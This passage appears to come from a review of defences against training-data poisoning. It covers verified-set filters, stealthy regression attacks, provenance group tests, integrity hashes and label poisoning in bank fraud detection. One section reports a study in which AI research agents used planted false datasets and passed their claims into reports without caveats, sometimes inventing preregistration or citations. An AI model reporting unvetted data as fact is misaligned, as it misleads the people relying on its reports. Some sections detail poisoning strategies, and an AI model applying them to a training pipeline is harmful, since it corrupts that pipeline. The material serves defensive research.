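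Both sums run over the verified images. The label g(j) is 1 if image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The constant τ, which the network learned during training, determines how strongly the closest verified images dominate the average. SAGE removes any image with a score of 0.5 or more.

An image equally similar to all 22 verified images scores 2/22, or 9%, so SAGE keeps it. SAGE removes an image only if the two poisoned examples outweigh the 20 clean ones. If τ is 10, the image must be about 0.23 more similar to the poisoned examples than to the clean ones, on a scale where identical images have a similarity of 1.

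Han and colleagues tested three attacks that slightly alter training images but keep their correct labels. The attacks aim to make the model misclassify one chosen image. Each attack poisoned 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. The ranges in the table cover three strengths of alteration, with 20 trials at each strength.

| Attack | Success, without and with SAGE | Poisoned images removed | Clean images removed |
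|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 15–35% → 0% | 490–497 | 272–506 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 95–100% → 0% | 496–500 | 336–358 |
| Gradient Matching | 75–100% → 0–5% | 480–496 | 331–417 |

Clean images made up 35% to 51% of the removals, but these were about 1% or less of all clean images. EPIC, a defence that uses no verified examples, also reduced one version of Gradient Matching to 5%, but it removed 20,174 images, compared with SAGE's 897.

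Models trained from scratch on SAGE's filtered data were about 90% accurate, five points below undefended models. Removing images may not be the main cause of the drop, because another defence, Deep k-NN, removed only 205 to 242 images in the same tests and its models were no more accurate.

The results were weaker elsewhere. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisoned images. The success rate of Bullseye Polytope fell from 30% to 10%, or from six of 20 trials to two. Against four backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, SAGE reduced the share of images on which the trigger worked from 90–94% to 13–46%.

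Which clean examples the set contains matters more than how many. When the team chose clean examples at random instead of taking two from each class, SAGE removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of 180 to 220. It also needed around five poisoned examples, up from two, to find most of the poison. A likely reason is that the poisoned images in one attack all share a label. If the verified set has no clean image with that label, honest images from the class may resemble the poisoned examples more than anything else in the set. (The 180 to 220 doesn't match the main results, in which SAGE removed about 350 to 500 clean images under the same attacks.)

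Han and colleagues do not claim that their defense works against an attacker who knows the verified set. They think an attacker is unlikely to know it, because an expert would normally choose the examples after the poisoning. A more serious threat is an attacker who makes the poisoned images unlike one another, so that finding two of them reveals little about the rest. This attacker doesn't need to know anything about the set or the network. Making the images more varied may make each one less effective, but Han and colleagues did not test that trade-off.

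### Poison that looks ordinary

Every resemblance test assumes that poison differs from good data in a way that the test can measure. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, challenged this assumption directly. They treated passing the filter as a condition that every poisoned point had to meet, then searched for the most damaging points that met it. These attacks broke defences that had worked against attackers who ignored the filter. (Some poisoned text likewise survives the filtering of language-model data.)

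The same work also contains an argument that favours the defender. Suppose a training set has 1,000 genuine points and 30 poisoned ones, and a good model misclassifies 50 of the genuine points. Even if it gets every poisoned point wrong, it makes 80 errors. Any model that makes fewer errors on the whole set must misclassify fewer than 80 genuine points, so its error rate on genuine data is below 8%, compared with 5% for the good model. A small amount of poison could therefore do only limited damage to a model that minimised its number of training errors.

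The number of errors is hard to minimise directly, so most training methods minimise a smoother measure in which a few badly wrong predictions can outweigh many slightly wrong ones. The argument also gives little protection from targeted attacks, since the 30 extra errors could be exactly the ones the attacker wants. Still, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang saw plenty of room for new defences with a firmer theoretical basis.

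#### When the defence is worse than none

Regression models predict a number, such as the interest rate on a loan. In 2018, Jagielski and colleagues tested a defence for these models called TRIM, which fits a model, keeps the points with the smallest errors, refits the model and repeats. They reported that with up to 20% poison, its error stayed within 1% of that of a model trained on clean data. Older statistical methods did much worse. With one of them, Huber regression, a poisoned model's error was more than three times as large as with no defence.

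Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, gave the attacker two goals, to damage the model and to avoid detection. A weight α between 0 and 1 sets the balance:

attacker's score = α × damage − (1 − α) × risk of detection

At α = 1, the attacker cares only about damage, and the poisoned points lie far from the genuine ones. As α falls, the poisoned points move into the normal scatter of the data and each does less harm, so the attacker needs more of them. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues consider it realistic for an attacker to control that many points where training data comes from sensors, because one flaw may affect every device from the same supplier. Their attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence.

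The tests used data on loan rates, heart disease, house prices and household energy use, with up to 45% of the data poisoned. When the attacker cared mostly about stealth (α = 0.1), most defences produced a larger error than no defence. Even against an attacker who ignored stealth, some defences helped only while less than about 15% of the data was poisoned. The pattern was similar for small neural networks.

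A filter can make things worse because it measures errors against a model that the poison has already shifted. With enough poison, the genuine points have the larger errors and the filter discards them. In one artificial example, TRIM rejected several genuine points and none of the poisoned ones. The team set these defences to reject 40% of the data whatever the actual level of poison, which may have added to the losses, but an operator wouldn't know the right figure either. A stealthy attack also does less damage to an undefended model than an aggressive attack does, so even a small loss from filtering can make the defence worse than none.

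#### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also proposed a defence, BayesClean, which uses neither a verified set nor an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned. It fits a linear model that estimates the uncertainty of its own predictions. If poisoned points are inconsistent with genuine ones, the estimated uncertainty grows and BayesClean accepts a wider range of values. This makes it less likely to discard genuine points just because poison has shifted the model. It keeps points near the prediction, flags those further away for inspection and rejects the furthest. In the experiments it rejected the flagged points too.

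BayesClean did about as well as the other defences against small, aggressive attacks. It did better than most of them once poison exceeded 20% to 30% of the data, including when the attacker tried to avoid detection. In an artificial example, TRIM began to miss poisoned points at about 24% poison, even though the team had supplied the number of poisoned points, while BayesClean still worked at 30%. With neural networks, BayesClean was competitive in most cases, but some models had larger errors with it than with no defence.

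These tests show an improvement against an attacker who doesn't know which defence is in use. An adaptive attacker could try to keep every poisoned point inside the range that BayesClean accepts, and none of the tests included such an attack.

### Small, outdated and contaminated sets

Another defence in the regression study, DUTI, does use a small trusted set, and looks for the training points that contribute most to errors on it. It performed well on three of the four datasets but poorly on house prices. The trusted set was always about 3% of the size of the training set, which came to 296 items for energy use but only eight for house prices. Eight examples are probably too few to represent a housing market, though the training set was also much smaller there.

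Han and colleagues report a similar decline for De-Pois, an image defence that by default assumes the operator has verified 20% of the training data. Its accuracy fell from about 0.9 to 0.7 as that share shrank towards 0.5%. For CIFAR-10, those shares equal 10,000 and 250 images.

SAGE needs far fewer examples, but finding its two poisoned ones may take a lot of work. In the CIFAR-10 tests, 1% of the images were poisoned, so a perfect inspector would have to check about 200 random images to find two. People often miss this kind of poison. In *Meta-Sift* (Zeng and colleagues, 2023), which Han and colleagues cite, 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images with subtle changes and correct labels. At that rate, finding two would take more than 1,400 inspections. A forensic expert should do better than an annotator, but would spend longer on each image.

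A verified set also goes out of date as behaviour changes, like the Android malware detectors that Haque and colleagues tested. Reject On Negative Impact could then reject a useful example of a new fraud because training on it slightly lowers accuracy on old cases. It would also accept poisoned examples that harm the model only on new cases.

Resemblance tests respond differently to change. A distance-based filter tends to reject anything new, whether honest or poisoned, while SAGE tends to accept it, because an image that resembles nothing in particular scores close to 9%. These tendencies are inferred from how the methods work, not measured. Han and colleagues used fixed image collections, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues split their data at random to exclude change over time. Gupta and Passerone's design lets an operator add a detector for each new attack, but someone must first recognise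 the attack and collect examples of it.

The most damaging fault in a verified set is contamination, meaning poisoned data that someone has verified as clean. Han and colleagues report that Zeng and colleagues tested five defences that use supposedly clean reference sets, and all five failed when less than 1% of the set was poisoned. For one of them, a single poisoned image among 100 led to worse results than random selection.

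Such a mistake is likely if inspectors miss 86% of the poison. Suppose again that 1% of the training data is poisoned, and that inspectors correctly pass every clean image. About 0.86% of the images they pass will be poisoned. A set of 20 images has a 16% chance of containing at least one poisoned image, a set of 100 has a 58% chance, and a set of 1,000 almost certainly contains one. A larger verified set represents the data better but is less likely to be entirely clean.

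SAGE's small set lowers this risk, but Han and colleagues didn't test what happens when an example marked clean is actually poisoned. Suppose a poisoned image is equally similar to the two known poisoned examples and to one poisoned example that the expert wrongly marked clean, and is unlike everything else in the set. Under SAGE's scoring rule, the image scores about 2/3, so SAGE still removes it. With two such mislabeled examples, the score falls to just under 1/2, and SAGE keeps the image.

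If the operator of a retraining loop adds submissions that passed the check to the verified set to keep it large and current, the set is no longer independent of the submissions. A poisoned input that passes once can then become part of the standard for judging later ones, which makes similar poison more likely to pass.

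## Checking a submission against outside records and its origin

Verified examples are scarce and go out of date, but most submissions arrive with information about their origin that an operator can also use. A payment comes from an account, a temperature reading from a particular sensor, and a web page from an address. Provenance is the record of a data item's origin and any later changes to it. The operator can also look for outside confirmation, such as a public dataset or another company's verdict on the same file. Either check may catch an attacker even when the submission's content looks perfect.

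### Judging a whole source at once

Reject On Negative Impact missed poison that did little harm item by item. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, tested everything from one source together. They reasoned that an attacker can usually compromise only some of the sources, such as a few sensors out of many, so the poison will be concentrated in those. Their first version is for partly trusted data, meaning that the operator also has a verified set:

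1. Sort the unverified data into groups with a common origin, such as the same device, account or firmware version.
2. Train one model on all the unverified data and another on the same data without one of the groups.
3. Compare the accuracy of the two models on the verified set.
4. If the model trained without the group is more accurate, drop the group.
5. Repeat with the next group.

If many slightly harmful items come from one device, the group test measures their combined effect. It also needs fewer training runs, since 10,000 submissions from 100 devices require about 100 comparisons instead of 10,000.

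The method depends on an origin that the attacker can't fake. Baracaldo and colleagues assume a system that attaches a tamper-proof record to every item, but some origins are reliable without one. A fraudster may misreport a purchase to the card company, for example, but can't change which account the purchase is posted to.

They tested the method on simulated devices, each supplying either only genuine data or only poison. The data were artificial points in two classes, and the attack mislabelled points and moved them towards the other class. The table shows the final model's accuracy when each device supplied 70 points. The item-by-item test is an improved version of Reject On Negative Impact.

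| Devices compromised | No defence | Item-by-item test | Group test | All poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.8% | 90.1% | 88.0% | 92.9% |
| 20% | 67.6% | 72.8% | 79.2% | 93.0% |
| 30% | 51.0% | 52.2% | 72.8% | 93.0% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 72.0% | 92.6% |
| 70% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 59.8% | 92.6% |

The group test helped most when 30% to 50% of the devices were compromised, although its models were still about 20 percentage points less accurate than models trained without poison. At 70%, they were about 33 percentage points less accurate. The test barely helped against the lightest attack, and with 50 data points per device and 10% of devices compromised, it was worse than no defence, with 83.4% accuracy against 85.8%. This is probably because misjudging an honest device removes all of that device's data from training. Baracaldo and colleagues warn that operators must choose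 group sizes carefully for this reason.

The method also needs a fairly large verified set. In a test with 200 poisoned points among 1,000, it needed at least 120 verified points to do better than no defence and about 280 to come close to perfect detection. In a second test, on handwritten digits, 150 verified images were enough, but the training set had only 120 images. An operator with that much verified data could train on it directly, and the experiments didn't compare the method with that option.

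*Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, a follow-up by the same researchers, adds a calibration step. The operator repeatedly leaves out a group of data known to be genuine and measures how much the model's accuracy changes. The operator then drops an unverified group only if leaving it out changes accuracy by more than the average of these trials plus one standard deviation. With 300 verified points, this version still improved the model when 70% of the devices were compromised. But if the chance differences follow a bell curve, about 16% of honest groups will also exceed the threshold, so an operator with ten honest devices would lose one or two of them in a typical round.

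Grouping helps only if the poison is concentrated in the operator's chosen groups. A thief who uses 100 stolen cards once each leaves one bad payment in each of 100 accounts, so grouping by account amounts to testing single payments. Grouping by shop or device might work better. Sybil identities cause a similar problem because an attacker can spread poison over as many accounts as it can open, although physical sensors are harder to add than accounts.

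### When none of the data is verified

Without a verified set, the operator has to measure accuracy on data that may be poisoned. The second version of the method, for fully untrusted data, randomly splits each source's data into a part for training and a part for evaluation. When it tests a source, it removes that source's data from both the training and evaluation data, so the source can't influence its own evaluation.

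Baracaldo and colleagues used a small simulation to show why a suspect source's points must be removed from the evaluation data as well as the training data. The true boundary between two classes was at 0, and 30 poisoned points from one source shifted the model's boundary to 2.84. Leaving the source out of training moved the boundary back to −0.20, but measured accuracy dropped from 82% to 78% because the evaluation data still contained the source's false labels. When those were also removed, leaving out the source raised accuracy to 93%, and the test correctly identified the source as compromised. This correction requires the provenance record, because nothing else links the source's training points to its evaluation points.

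The follow-up tested this version on images of the digits 0 and 4. The defence improved the model when less than 25% of the data was poisoned. In the results, it did no better at 25% than using no defence, although the paper says elsewhere that it still helps at that level. In an experiment with 12 devices, an attacker would need to control only three to reach 25%.

Two compromised devices can also protect each other. In another simulation, device A supplied poison that shifted the boundary, and device B supplied falsely labelled points between the shifted boundary and the true one. Removing A moved the boundary back towards its true position, so the model disagreed with B's false labels. Measured accuracy dropped from 89% to 78%, so A appeared to be a valuable source. B can similarly make an honest device look harmful.

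Device B's own points still look like poison, and the test caught B in the simulation. The proposed defence therefore rechecks every other device each time one turns out to be compromised. For 100 devices, this could raise the number of comparisons from 100 to about 10,000. Baracaldo and colleagues tried the defence only on this small artificial example, with two colluding devices.

### Filtering before training and again after mistakes

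*Utilizing Data Provenance to Defend Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Sultana, Booth and colleagues, 2021), a patent application from Intel, claims a provenance-based system that removes untrusted data, trains a model on the rest, uses the model's misclassifications to find malicious items, and trains again without them. Intel filed the application on 10 August 2021, and it was published on 2 December 2021 as US 2021/0374247 A1. Publication doesn't establish that the system works.

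The main example is a city's traffic cameras. The first filter discards images without an authenticated record of their origin. It then scores the remaining images on their source's reputation, on whether the source is sending its usual kind of data at its usual rate, and on whether neighbouring cameras recorded something similar at the same time. An outlier detector removes images with unusual scores. The comparison with neighbours is a cross-check with a familiar weakness, since a real event seen by only one camera may look like tampering.

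The second filter starts with images that the deployed model got wrong, along with the right answers, and traces the training data responsible to their sources. It then measures how each source's data affected the model and removes the harmful ones. This could expose some attacks that the group test misses. A well-made backdoor leaves accuracy on clean data unchanged, as Sultana and colleagues note, so comparing accuracy with and without a source wouldn't reveal it. But the second filter can act only after the attack has worked and someone has noticed.

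The application includes a simulated backdoor attack on two image collections, in which the poisoned model classified a 0 with the trigger as a 1. The application gives no figures for how well either filter stops the attack.

### Hashes and signatures

Provenance is useful only if nobody can change the data or the record without being noticed. A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one character of the file gives a different code, and finding a second file with the same code is practically impossible. An operator who stored the code when collecting a file can recalculate it later to check whether the file has changed.

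Publishers of large web datasets often distribute a list of addresses instead of the content. Each user downloads the content later, and by then someone else may have taken control of an address and replaced what was there. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues proposed integrity hashes as a defence in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*. The publisher lists a hash next to each address, and the user discards any download that doesn't match. The check also rejects pages with harmless changes, such as a corrected error or a resized picture.

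A digital signature adds proof of origin. In the Intel design, a device calculates one hash over both the data and their provenance record and then signs it, so nobody can alter either part or attach the record to different data without invalidating the signature. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a study of attacks on models that classify sounds, proposes using signatures with a Merkle tree. The tree starts with a hash of each item and repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until a single hash represents the whole dataset, so a change to any item changes the final hash.

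None of this shows that the original content was true. A web page that was false when the publisher calculated its hash will pass the check for as long as it stays the same. The follow-up by Baracaldo and colleagues gives the example of a regulator that uses sensors around factories to learn which emissions harm air quality. A factory manager could release a harmful chemical next to the sensors on days when the air is otherwise clean, so that the model doesn't associate the chemical with bad air. The data would be poisoned even though the sensor is genuine, its signature is valid and its measurement is correct.

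In a retraining loop, a new submission also has no earlier version to compare it with, so the operator can't use hashes to decide whether to admit it. Hashes can still protect the verified set and the data already admitted from later tampering.

### Can AI agents recognise a false dataset?

Operators may want to let AI agents, which can search the web, run code and write reports, decide whether a dataset of unfamiliar origin is credible. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested how well such agents cope with poisoned datasets. They had the agents retrieve the data for analysis but did not retrain any model on it, so the results show how well an agent judges outside data and not how much damage the data would do in training.

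Gyevnár and colleagues took genuine public data on five topics: hiring discrimination, immigration and birth rates in Europe, police traffic stops in Philadelphia, the safety of self-driving cars, and the effect of generative AI on people's motivation. For each topic, they made two false versions of the data, one that contradicted the finding the genuine data supported and one that exaggerated it. Every false version came with a misleading description. To keep the false versions away from the public, the team put them in private repositories that the agents could search as if they were public.

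The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Each received three research requests per topic, ranging from one neutral sentence to a long request for critical analysis. None mentioned a particular dataset. Five repetitions of every combination made 450 runs.

The agents retrieved the false dataset in 84.22% of runs. The attack succeeded fully in 223 runs (49.56%), meaning false statistics or conclusions reached the final report without a caveat. In another 9.78%, the agent reported false results but added a caveat or noticed that something was wrong. False versions that contradicted the original finding worked about as often as those that exaggerated it.

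Agents flagged a problem in 27 of the 450 runs (6%). In 23 of these, they blamed an error in the research methods, so they recognised deliberate manipulation in only four. The full success rate was 62.0% for Gemini, 55.3% for Claude and 31.3% for Codex. It also varied by topic, from 35.6% for self-driving cars to 68.9% for AI and motivation.

More critical requests led to fewer false conclusions but did not clearly improve detection. The share of reports with a false conclusion fell from 61.33% with the shortest request to 26.67% with the most critical one, while the detection rate rose from 3.33% to 6.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some agents given the critical request never found the false dataset, and others set it aside as unsuitable for the analysis. An attacker who could make the dataset appear higher in search results might reverse part of the drop in false conclusions.

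Finding the genuine dataset too did not always help agents spot the false one. Some of the false descriptions claimed that the new version fixed methodological flaws in the original study, and agents sometimes believed this and questioned the genuine data instead. Agents also gave the false data credentials that nobody had claimed. One reported that the study had been registered in advance, and another reported that a peer-reviewed paper cited the false dataset, when the paper had cited only the original.

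### A five-part audit

Gyevnár and colleagues then ran another 450 tests, with 150 in each of three conditions. The baseline used the shortest request. The second condition added a persona, an instruction to behave as an honest, rigorous and critical scientist. The third kept the persona and added an audit with five checks:

- whether credible publications use the dataset
- whether signs of popularity, such as downloads and stars, support it
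- whether simple statistics reveal anomalies
- whether it agrees with other datasets on the same topic
- whether someone may have manipulated it deliberately

| Condition | False dataset used in the analysis | False results reported, with or without a caveat | Problem flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 86.0% | 77.33% | 8.0% |
| Persona | 80.7% | 55.33% | 30.67% |
| Persona and audit | 40.0% | 8.67% | 77.33% |

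The attack still succeeded fully in 16.67% of runs with the persona alone, but in none of the 150 runs with the audit. That is a strong result, though a true rate of up to about 2.5% would be consistent with it. The agents still used the false dataset in 60 of the 150 audited runs, and its results appeared in 13 reports, each time with a caveat or a partial warning. A caveat may be enough for a human reader, but an operator who used the same audit to decide what enters the training data would have to turn its findings into a firm decision to accept or reject.

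Disagreement with other datasets was the best predictor of whether an agent would label the false dataset high-risk. Statistical anomalies, such as impossible values or numbers spread too evenly, were the second-best predictor, followed by the checks on publications and popularity. A worse score on agreement with other datasets multiplied the odds of a high-risk label by an estimated factor of about 648, and a worse score on anomalies by about 145. These effects are so large partly because the agents derived the label from the same scores. They show which checks the agents relied on, but may overstate how well each check would separate false data from genuine data.

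The three agents often missed different cases. Treating a dataset as suspicious if any agent flagged it raised detection with the audit by 18.67 percentage points, to 96%. Three fully independent agents, each with a 77% detection rate, would have reached about 99%, so the agents' errors overlapped only a little. The combined rule would presumably also increase false alarms. In three cases the audit advised against using a genuine dataset because it contained real anomalies, which Gyevnár and colleagues report as a false positive rate of 2%.

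These tests didn't include an adaptive attacker. The person who made the false datasets didn't see the research requests and didn't design the datasets to pass the audit. Only one false version of a dataset was online at a time, so the most influential check always compared a single false dataset with honest ones. An attacker who published several false datasets that agreed with one another would test that check much harder. Popularity is even easier to fake. Gyevnár and colleagues note that three of the four hosting platforms they used count a dataset owner's own downloads, and that fake accounts are easy to create.

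The tests covered only tables of data on contested social questions. Agents might spot false claims more easily in medicine or physics, where the facts are more settled, or less easily, because the data are harder to understand. A language model scored the reports, though it agreed well with a human who checked 10% of them.

### When the outside source becomes the target

An attacker who corrupts an outside source can reach every operator that trusts it. The antivirus industry had this problem years before AI agents did. Antivirus firms share information about malware, partly through VirusTotal, which shows many scanners' verdicts on each uploaded file. A firm can save work by copying another firm's verdict, but this also spreads any mistake in that verdict.

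In 2010 the Russian firm Kaspersky Lab uploaded 20 harmless files to VirusTotal as an experiment, which it then made public. Kaspersky Lab (2015) said it wanted to draw attention to firms that block a file only because others have flagged it, without examining what the file does. It also said that in 2012 an unknown party uploaded bad files to the service, which led several firms, including Kaspersky, to flag legitimate files as malware. Leading antivirus firms met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to discuss the incidents but did not establish who was responsible.

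In August 2015, Reuters' *Ex-Employees Say Antivirus Giant Faked Malware to Damage Rivals* reported that two former Kaspersky employees had accused the company of tricking rival products into classifying harmless files as malicious. According to iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, the alleged targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast, and the alleged motive was partly to punish smaller firms for imitating Kaspersky's software. According to Schneier on Security's *Did Kaspersky Fake Malware?* (2015), the former employees described copies of common program files that had been altered to look infected. A rival that learned to flag the altered copy might then also flag the original on its customers' computers.

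Kaspersky Lab called the accusations "meritless and simply false" and said it had never run a secret campaign against competitors. The accusers were anonymous. The head of Dr.Web, a Russian competitor, told Krebs on Security (2015) that both his company and Kaspersky had experimented with ways to expose firms that blindly accepted others' findings. His account supports the claim that copying was a known problem, but not the claim of sabotage.

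Copied verdicts directly threaten training data. If three of the four antivirus engines that Haque and colleagues required for a malware label had copied the fourth, the label would rest on one engine's verdict. An operator who relies on several outside records needs to know where the information in each one came from.

Websites make this harder because one party can publish the same false claim on many of them. A program that counts matching pages will treat ten such sites as ten confirmations. Honest people may then add further false support. Gyevnár and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which scientists publish conclusions based on a poisoned dataset, and later agents take those conclusions as independent support for it. They cite a case reported in *Nature* in 2026, in which scientists invented a disease and AI systems told people it was real. Tracing each page to its original source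 would help. So would the certificates that Gyevnár and colleagues suggest, in which a trusted third party confirms that a dataset is real.

A curated reference is harder to flood with false claims than the open web. In *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues checked the output of medical language models against a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between things, such as a drug and the disease it treats. A program can compare a model's statements with these links. Gyevnár and colleagues point out that such graphs are built from the scientific literature, so an attack that corrupted enough of the literature could corrupt them too. The check also happens after training, so it doesn't screen the training data. It may stop a false statement from reaching a patient, but the poisoned model remains in use, and the graph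 can't confirm or refute a statement about something it doesn't contain.

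## Retraining on confirmed cases: the evidence from bank fraud detection

Banks can check a payment by asking the customer who supposedly made it, an outside source that an attacker has trouble corrupting. The customer's answer doesn't depend on a website, another firm's verdict or the bank's own model. If a fraud detector learned only from payments that customers had confirmed or denied, a fraudster would find it hard to plant a false example. But a bank can ask about very few payments, so most of the "genuine" labels in its training data mean only that nobody has complained.

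### How a payment gets its label

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017), by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, draws on an industrial partner's system to describe the stages a card payment passes through. The terminal first checks the PIN, the balance and whether the card is active. Fixed rules then block payments that look clearly fraudulent. The company authorises the rest but keeps examining them, using rules that investigators wrote and a model that learns from past payments. The most suspicious payments become alerts.

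A payment can then get its label in one of three ways:

- An investigator calls the cardholder about an alert and records the answer. The investigator usually checks the card's other recent payments too, so one call can produce several labels.
- The cardholder notices an unfamiliar payment and disputes it.
- Nobody disputes the payment for a set time, such as a month, and the company counts it as genuine.

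Investigators can check only a few alerts a day and customers dispute only a small share of payments, so nearly all payments are labelled genuine by default once enough time passes without a report of fraud. If both the detector and the cardholder miss a fraud, as with the stolen-card payment described earlier, it enters the training data as genuine. The detector's output therefore affects which labels are accepted into its own training data.

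Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments, 500 of them fraudulent. The detector flags 450 of the frauds, and customers report 40 of the other 50 before the bank retrains. The remaining ten enter the training data labelled as genuine. They make up only 0.01% of the payments with that label, but they are all of a kind that the detector already has trouble recognising. The 40 reported frauds counteract their effect on the next model, since they are correctly labelled examples of similar fraud. The harm therefore depends largely on how many of the missed frauds customers report before the bank retrains.

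Wrong labels can do a lot of damage in fraud detection. *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a 2026 survey, describes an experiment on insurance claims in which flipping 5% of the labels reduced the share of frauds caught from 88% to 47%. The experimenters flipped labels at random, and 5% is far more than 0.01%. Missed frauds are much rarer, but they are all wrongly labelled legitimate, which helps the fraudster.

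### Late labels

*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports how long the operator of a working system took to block compromised cards. The operator blocked only 1% of them within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days.

A bank that retrained every night and counted everything unreported as genuine would therefore mislabel frauds on about 70% of newly compromised cards. Waiting ten days would prevent most of these errors, but the model would learn nothing from the latest ten days of undisputed payments. Frauds that nobody ever notices presumably don't appear in these figures, so no waiting period would prevent every error.

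A bank might shorten the wait by checking later payments on the same card. More than 90% of accounts had at least one further payment within a day, and some compromised cards that were still undetected by then had three or more. A second detector that examined these payments could find some of the frauds before the bank retrained.

Late labels also make it harder to tell how well the current model is doing. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) cites experiments by Parreira and Prati on eleven datasets, in which measured performance fell as the delay grew. Statistical tests for changes in the data have a similar limitation if they rely on labels. They cover only the cases whose labels have arrived, so they miss a new fraud that passes as genuine.

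### Selective labels

If the delay in getting labels is unrelated to the model's decision or the true label, an estimate of the model's performance is only out of date. The estimate becomes biased when the model's decision affects which labels arrive. For instance, a lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan.

In fraud detection, the payments that quickly get reliable labels are those the model rated most suspicious. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) warns that selecting payments this way makes the training data unrepresentative. Training data made up only of investigated alerts would contain many obvious frauds and many false alarms, but few ordinary purchases and hardly any frauds of the kind the model misses.

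Random checks would remove this bias but would take a lot of work. If 1% of payments are fraudulent and the detector misses a tenth of those, investigators would have to check about 1,000 random payments to find one missed fraud. *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015) describes a large number of such checks as unacceptable to a company, since most would find nothing of interest.

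Their own solution keeps the investigators' labels separate from the delayed ones. The two groups differ in age and in their share of fraud. If half the alerts are correct, half of the investigated payments are frauds, compared with less than 1% of payments overall. The investigators' labels would have little effect on a single model trained on everything. With 100,000 payments and 100 investigated alerts a day, a week of recent feedback plus a week of older, delayed labels gives 700 investigated payments among 700,700, or 0.1%.

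Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore trained one model on the feedback and another on the delayed labels, then averaged their estimates:

probability of fraud = (estimate from feedback + estimate from delayed labels) / 2

If the feedback model estimates the probability of fraud at 80% and the other model at 10%, the payment's score is the average, 45%. That may put it among the day's alerts, because investigators take as many of the highest-scoring payments as they can handle. In the 2015 experiments on two sets of real card payments, the team retrained both models daily, and the alerts were substantially more precise than those from a single model. The team attributed this to a faster reaction to new behaviour, and further tests with changes introduced on known days supported that explanation.

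These experiments measured accuracy with no attacker trying to poison the model. Separate training should give some protection, because a missed fraud can't enter the feedback as genuine unless a cardholder wrongly confirms it. But a kind of fraud that never raises an alert will rarely appear in the feedback, and the model trained on delayed labels will still learn from any that customers overlook.

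### Missed frauds as poison

Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023), in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, simulated a thief who benefits from these default labels. As far as they knew, nobody had studied poisoning in fraud detection before. They used two sets of online transfers from an Italian bank, about 584,000 from 2012–13 and 471,000 from 2014–15, which experts had inspected and confirmed as genuine. They then added artificial frauds to both sets and a few real ones to the later set, bringing the share of frauds to 0.73% in the first and 1.02% in the second.

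The targets were six detectors. Five used common methods: logistic regression, a support vector machine, a neural network, and two methods based on decision trees (random forest and XGBoost). The sixth, which the team called an active-learning system, combined the random forest with a network that looks for unusual transfers. The detectors caught 90% to 94% of ordinary frauds and wrongly flagged 4% to 9% of genuine transfers.

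In each simulation, the thief could observe the accounts of thirty customers and send transfers from them for two months. If the detector flagged a transfer, the bank protected that customer from further theft. If it missed one, the transfer entered the training data as genuine. The thief had no direct control over labels. The team tested three levels of knowledge:

- With no knowledge of the detector, the thief had only some of the victims' past transfers and a substitute detector trained on the earlier dataset.
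- With partial knowledge, the thief also knew which features the bank's detector used and when the bank retrained it.
- With full knowledge, the thief had an exact copy of the detector.

A missed fraud can influence later decisions if the detector is retrained with that fraud labelled as genuine. Suppose the detector flags a customer's transfers to an unfamiliar account when they exceed about €1,000. Retraining on several missed frauds just below that amount, all labelled as genuine, may raise the threshold to €1,200 and let a larger theft pass.

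The detectors compared each transfer with the customer's earlier ones, for example by counting recent payments to the same account. Any fraud they missed became part of that history, so a later fraud could look more familiar even before the bank retrained.

#### The losses

With full knowledge, the thief avoided detection entirely. The average total loss across thirty victims ranged from €213,026 to €1,029,231, depending on the detector and on how quickly the thief raised the amounts. The largest loss, with the support vector machine, was about €34,000 per victim.

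When the thief lacked full knowledge, the averages ranged from €41,995 to €388,342. The detectors eventually protected 53% to 91% of the victims, but often only after the thief had taken a lot of money. Knowing the features and the retraining schedule gave the thief no consistent advantage over knowing nothing.

The choice of detector mattered more. A thief with no knowledge who raised the amounts quickly stole €349,876 from customers when the bank used the support vector machine, but €65,107 when it used the random forest. All these figures are averages of only three simulations with randomly chosen victims. Paladini and colleagues acknowledge that the substitute detector may have been unusually good because it learned from the same bank's transfers.

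Customers in the simulation never complain, so only the detector can stop a theft. A real customer might well notice €34,000 missing within two months. If complaints about transfers arrive as quickly as the reports that lead banks to block cards, many of these thefts would end within ten days. The bank could then correct the labels, although it might already have trained a model on the wrong ones.

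#### What retraining added

Paladini and colleagues compared retraining every week with retraining every two weeks and found no substantial difference in the thief's success. The main exception was the neural network against a thief with full knowledge. Losses were €728,843 to €913,697 with weekly retraining and €461,355 to €555,422 with retraining every two weeks. More frequent retraining may have given the thief more chances to benefit from earlier successes, but the other detectors showed no such increase.

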